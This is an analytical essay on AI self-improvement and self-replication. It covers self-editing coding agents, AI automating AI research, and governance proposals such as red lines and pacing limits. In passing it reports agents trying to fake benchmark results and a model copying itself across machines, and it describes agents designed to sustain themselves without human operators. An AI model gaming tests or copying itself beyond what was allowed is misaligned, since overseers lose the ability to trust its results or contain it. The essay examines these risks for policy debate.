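In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting program called the Gödel machine. It would be able to change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help it achieve its goals. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a practical way to build the machine, partly because useful changes to a program can rarely be proved to help, and researchers later tested changes instead of requiring proof.

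*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes the best-known example, a population of coding agents. In each round, the software picks agents from an archive, has each one edit its own code, and tests the new versions. It adds those that still work to the archive and discards the others. Keeping many versions helps because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

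The agents did improve themselves, because they wrote changes that made them better at writing code. But they edited only their harness. The weights of their language models stayed fixed, and the agents couldn't alter the software that chose the parents and maintained the archive. People wrote that software and decided that success on programming tasks would count as improvement.

Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools during a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. The second system addresses the distinction Thorstad drew in Turing's case, since an agent that writes excellent code may be poor at producing better agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a 2026 system called Hyperagents that goes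 further by letting agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

No matter how much of itself a system can edit, it needs a test of what counts as better. If it could also rewrite the test, it could raise its score without improving, much as OpenAI's agents tried to fake their benchmark results in July. Either someone outside the system has to make sure the test stays valid, or the test's result has to depend on something that happens in the world, such as whether a program runs faster.

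Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses tests of that kind. It has Gemini language models propose changes to a program, measures the results automatically and builds on the best. AlphaEvolve made one part of the software used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. So Gemini helped to speed up the training of its own successors, but only slightly, because the rest of the training went no faster, as Amdahl's law would predict. Google's engineers chose the target and decided to use the result.

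### AI at work on AI research

AI companies now use their models throughout the development of new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 4, "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26 per cent of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, meaning that it did large parts under close direction. It had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

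Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any given time, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Those numbers come from Anthropic, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* cautions that no standard method exists for measuring automation and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who may be able to check the numbers.

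AI can do a large share of the work without greatly increasing its speed. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Yet in its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been otherwise.

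Much of the difference probably comes from steps that AI has not sped up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. The amount of code can also rise much faster than what engineers learn from it, for example if they write ten versions of an experiment where they used to write one.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a part of the work that is harder to automate. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. They gave leading agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made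 no substantial progress towards answering the questions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue approaches different from their own. But they know the problem better than other reviewers would, and the result fits what happened at Anthropic, where coding sped up far more than research did.

Other tests suggest that judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. But choosing well at one point in a project is much easier than finding a good answer over six days, because an agent can make many sensible choices and still follow a line of research that leads nowhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes a benchmark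 that asks models to rerun published research from its code and data. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but in these tasks somebody else has already chosen the question and found the answer.

Anthropic's staff use Claude to build its successor, but Claude does not yet do this by itself. They choose the goals, review the code and decide when to train a new model. The system that improves itself is Anthropic as a whole, including its staff, computers and models, and the models' share of the work is growing quickly.

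### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help with research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. From past data, they infer that raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. They assume that this gain requires about 15 per cent more research effort, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, it supplies enough extra effort to produce the next point.

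The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

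Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's research is less than twice as fast, as the company judged in August, the same calculation gives at most about 4 per cent per point. The threshold is also uncertain, because it relies on estimates of algorithmic progress from 2024 and guesses about how companies divide their spending. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

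The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to expand its use of coding agents this much unless it found them useful, though each use might bring only a small benefit.

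Forecasters disagree about how soon this might matter. In August 2025, experts put the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029 at 20 per cent, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 8 per cent. Both groups measured progress by the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. In May 2026 Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI would be able to build its own successor. Clark's forecast doesn't conflict with the others, because an AI might be able to build its successor without tripling the speed of progress.

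If the feedback does pass the threshold, it may not stay above it. If AI can improve only some of the procedures that training depends on, the others will come to take up most of the computing, and the acceleration will stop until AI learns to improve them too. Some procedures can also only be improved so far. Software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can't get more than twice as fast on that chip.

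Acceleration may also be confined to a narrow range of skills. AI improves fastest at tasks with quick and reliable tests, such as making a program run faster or solving a mathematical problem. These skills could be enough to drive further progress of the same kind, so a system might get rapidly better at optimising its own code without getting much better at medicine, management or the open-ended research questions that the agents failed to answer in July. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but a narrow system might eventually discover a better way of learning, and the benefits would then spread to other skills.

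## Whether people will build machines that copy and improve themselves

AI companies invest in automating their own research because they expect to profit from it, and Lex Fridman thought that profit would lead people to build self-replicating machines too. In the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he told Hawkins that self-replication seemed "a good way to make a lot of money". He argued that the more intelligent the systems are, the more tempting it becomes to sell products that reproduce. He had in mind a factory that makes robots. Automating each stage of production saves money, and a company that keeps automating may end up with machines that build machines.

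The argument works best for physical machines. A factory that could build another factory unaided would be enormously valuable, and if each factory built one copy a year, one would become 1,024 in ten years. But Hawkins doubted that anyone would achieve this kind of replicator within a century. A software company that wants a thousand more instances of its model can already start them and pay only to run them, so it would save little by having the model copy itself. It would also lose sales if copies multiplied on machines it didn't control. Seed companies have a similar problem with crops, and some make farmers promise not to replant what they harvest.

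Companies may end up with self-copying software more because it is convenient than because it is profitable. An agent that looks after a busy service is more useful if it can start extra instances at night without waking an engineer. If some of those instances are copies of the agent with the same permissions, the company has a self-replicating system, even though nobody decided to build one.

Self-improvement is much more directly profitable than self-replication, and companies pursue it openly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, like many of its competitors, is working towards recursive self-improvement. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fridman's reasoning was about self-replication, but it applies better to self-improvement.

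Hawkins was willing to suppose Fridman was right about the money. He thought this was a reason to regulate self-replication, as societies regulate other things that enrich someone and harm many, but not a reason to give up intelligent machines. He expected such machines to help people understand and reduce the risks. He also said nobody should ever create a self-replicating system.

### One developer in a hundred

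Ensuring that nobody builds self-copying AI would be hard. A minute earlier, Hawkins had said that engineered viruses are dangerous because they cost little to make and a few terrorists would be enough. If self-copying AI is similar, a rule against building it may fail even if almost everyone obeys it.

Suppose that 100 developers each have a 3 per cent chance of releasing a self-copying system, and that their chances are independent. (The 3 per cent is invented.) The chance that at least one of them does so is:

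```
1 - 0.97^100 = 0.95
```

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff, and react to the same laws and accidents. If they were so alike that either all of them released such a system or none did, the chance of any release would be only 3 per cent. More realistically, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone publishes an easy method of building self-copying agents. If that happens, each developer has a 21 per cent chance of releasing one, and if it doesn't, each has a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 3 per cent per developer, but the chance of at least one release falls to 67 per cent. If the method is published, though, the outcome is worse than under independence, because about 21 developers would release such systems at around the same time.

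| Assumption | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| 100 independent developers at 3% | 95% |
| The same average, but a shared method may appear | 67% |
| All 100 behave identically | 3% |
| Rules cut every developer's chance to 0.3% | 26% |
| 90 developers comply perfectly, ten stay at 3% | 26% |

The last two rows describe different policies with the same result. A tenfold reduction helps a great deal, but it mostly delays the outcome. If the chance is 26 per cent for one year and nothing else changes, it is back to 95 per cent over ten years.

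Competition can also make developers loosen their standards together. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. One careless company could then raise the risk from the others. And 100 may be far too low, because anyone who downloads a capable open-weight model and has the hardware to run it could try to build a self-copying agent.

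The calculation covers only releases, and a released system may fail to spread. If defenders wiped out nine in ten released systems early, the chance that at least one took hold would also be 26 per cent. Clark suggests that people may need to release agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. That could work, but it would give well-meaning people a reason to build software that spreads. In 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia, which broke into computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and install the security update they lacked. Welchia caused so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

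### Agents that pay their own rent

Some developers have publicly set out to build what Hawkins said nobody should. In 2024, Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing for blockchain projects, launched Spore.fun, a survival contest for AI agents. According to Phala, each agent creates a cryptocurrency token and tries to raise the token's total value to $500,000. Agents that succeed may "reproduce", passing on their traits with mutations, and those that fail destroy themselves. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside.

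The design of these agents seems to conflict with Phala's claim that they evolve without human intervention. A token is worth what buyers will pay for it, so speculators help decide which agents reproduce, and they may prefer a funny name to a useful skill. People also wrote the rules of reproduction and supplied the servers and the harness. The sealed processor protects an agent from tampering, but the machine's owner can still turn the machine off.

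*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the project as an experiment in open-environment evolution, in which the agents deal with real markets and real people instead of a closed simulation. The project is better evidence about evolution than about self-replication, because the agents depend on others for much of their copying, as navel oranges do.

Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen promoted in early 2026, has a more explicit aim. In the project's introductory file, Wen defines an automaton as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator. It has to earn the money for its own servers, and "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." But in an update to the same file, Wen says he has bought more servers for the cloud service behind the project and asks volunteers to fix whatever breaks, so at that stage the agents still depended on a person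 to expand the infrastructure they ran on.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, repeats his claim that thousands of agents were already running autonomously and upgrading themselves, and that they were using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they competed for revenue on prediction markets and in selling software. Nobody seems to have checked his figures independently. Spending credits is also easier than earning money. An agent that runs on donated credits stops when they run out, and it can support a line of copies only if it earns more than it costs to run. Convincing evidence would be accounts showing that agents had covered their own costs for months and paid for their copies out of the surplus.

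So these projects are weak evidence that agents can sustain themselves, but good evidence that some people want them to. Wen presents his work as a contribution to safety because he thinks it is better to build autonomous AI openly than in secret. Openness lets outsiders study the code, but it also lets them run it, which raises the number of people who might release a version that works.

### Rules that join copying to improving

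Researchers proposed restrictions well before any of this. Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to recursively improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. Principle 22 is milder than Hawkins's rule because it would allow such systems under control. It also applies only to systems "designed to" do these things, so it would not cover the case Omohundro warned about, in which an agent copies itself because copying helps with some other task.

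In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western experts went further at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a rule that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule covers exact copies and the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, counts 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

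The words "be able to" make this rule very strict, because they forbid an ability even in a system that never uses it. On a literal reading, Qwen3.6-27B had probably broken the rule by May 2026, in Palisade's chain of copies. The researchers had approved the experiment and arranged the targets, but the model needed no help with the copying. Because copying an AI system is ordinary computer work, a developer has only two ways to comply. It can make the model worse at such work, and therefore much less useful, or it can keep the model away from its weights and from other machines. The second option isn't available for a model that anyone can download.

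Later proposals put more weight on how AI systems behave. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting of the same group, asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems "will not cross red lines" such as those from Beijing. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of what AI systems must not do. A developer can meet such a rule with a capable model that reliably asks permission first, although proving that a model always will is much harder than showing that it has so far.

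The European Union has put similar concerns into law. The preamble to its AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible risks of general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the code of practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. The code makes loss of control one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, which is a much lighter duty than never creating the risk.

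### How companies rank the two dangers

AI companies have separated copying from improving and given priority to monitoring improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the category "Model Autonomy" into parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for each major release and sets thresholds for. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became a Research Category, a topic for further study with no threshold.

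OpenAI has set two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. The sign would be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that pace, an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

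OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It said self-improvement qualified because a sudden acceleration might be hard to follow and reverse. For replication, it judged that its account of how harm would occur was not yet mature enough. That judgment was defensible in April 2025, when the best evidence came from models copying themselves on request to machines they already had access to, but it is harder to defend after the tests of 2026.

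Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped that threshold but kept those for automating AI research. Anthropic had already replaced its replication threshold in October 2024 with a checkpoint for further testing.

Tracking hacking skills, as OpenAI does, indirectly covers agents that spread by breaking into computers, but not an agent that earned money honestly and rented its servers, as Automaton is meant to. OpenAI's definition of dangerous replication also excludes law-abiding copies, however many there are, because it requires illegal acts that add up to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

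The most effective measures against self-replication may be ones that don't mention it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework and isolate its research systems more strictly. By November, OpenAI believed that the most advanced models should be trained with no live internet access, and it was using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model that can't reach another computer can't copy itself there, whatever its motives. This protection weakens when the model is released and customers give it access to their own machines.

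### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

By the summer of 2026, self-improvement was the main worry inside the leading AI companies. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing down, because each company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone. It does not call for a pause, and it does not discuss self-copying.

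On 30 November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile news post, quotes him as calling it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

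A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. If a new generation takes four months, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to seven months at most, while Anthropic's 14-day wait adds about a tenth. If automation shortened the cycle to one month, the 90-day wait would make it four, slowing the loop to a quarter of its speed. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. However, the wait limits how often a better model can join the research, not how much better each model is. As described, it applies to newly trained models, so it might not cover an agent that improves by rewriting its harness.

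The difference between 14 days and 90 reflects the problem the employees described. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited three months alone could lose its whole lead. A law would impose the same delay on its American rivals. It would not bind Chinese developers, whom he puts six to twelve months behind, so he also wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic would benefit commercially from holding back its competitors, which is a reason to examine the details but doesn't make the argument wrong.

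Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator. He says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI with human interests but none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it, and he expects the large companies to write the rules to suit themselves. That is a real danger with any licensing system. But if the companies decide instead, the decision still depends on a few people, who answer to shareholders.

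### Limits on intelligence itself

Hawkins wanted to regulate replication but not intelligence. Some politicians and companies now propose to limit intelligence directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, because they think slowing its development is not enough. One argument for a ban is that rules against particular acts, such as self-copying, may not restrain a system that surpasses people as far as people surpass other animals, because it might find a harmful act that no rule mentions.

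OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts a weaker form of this argument. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It argues that even an AI with good goals might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. It suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Prediction is central to Hawkins's definition of intelligence, so these limits would cap something very close to what he called "not risky at all".

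Such a cap might slow self-improvement, which needs a system that is good at research, but it would do much less to limit copying. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's chain, has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, and a limit meant for superintelligence would not have applied to it.
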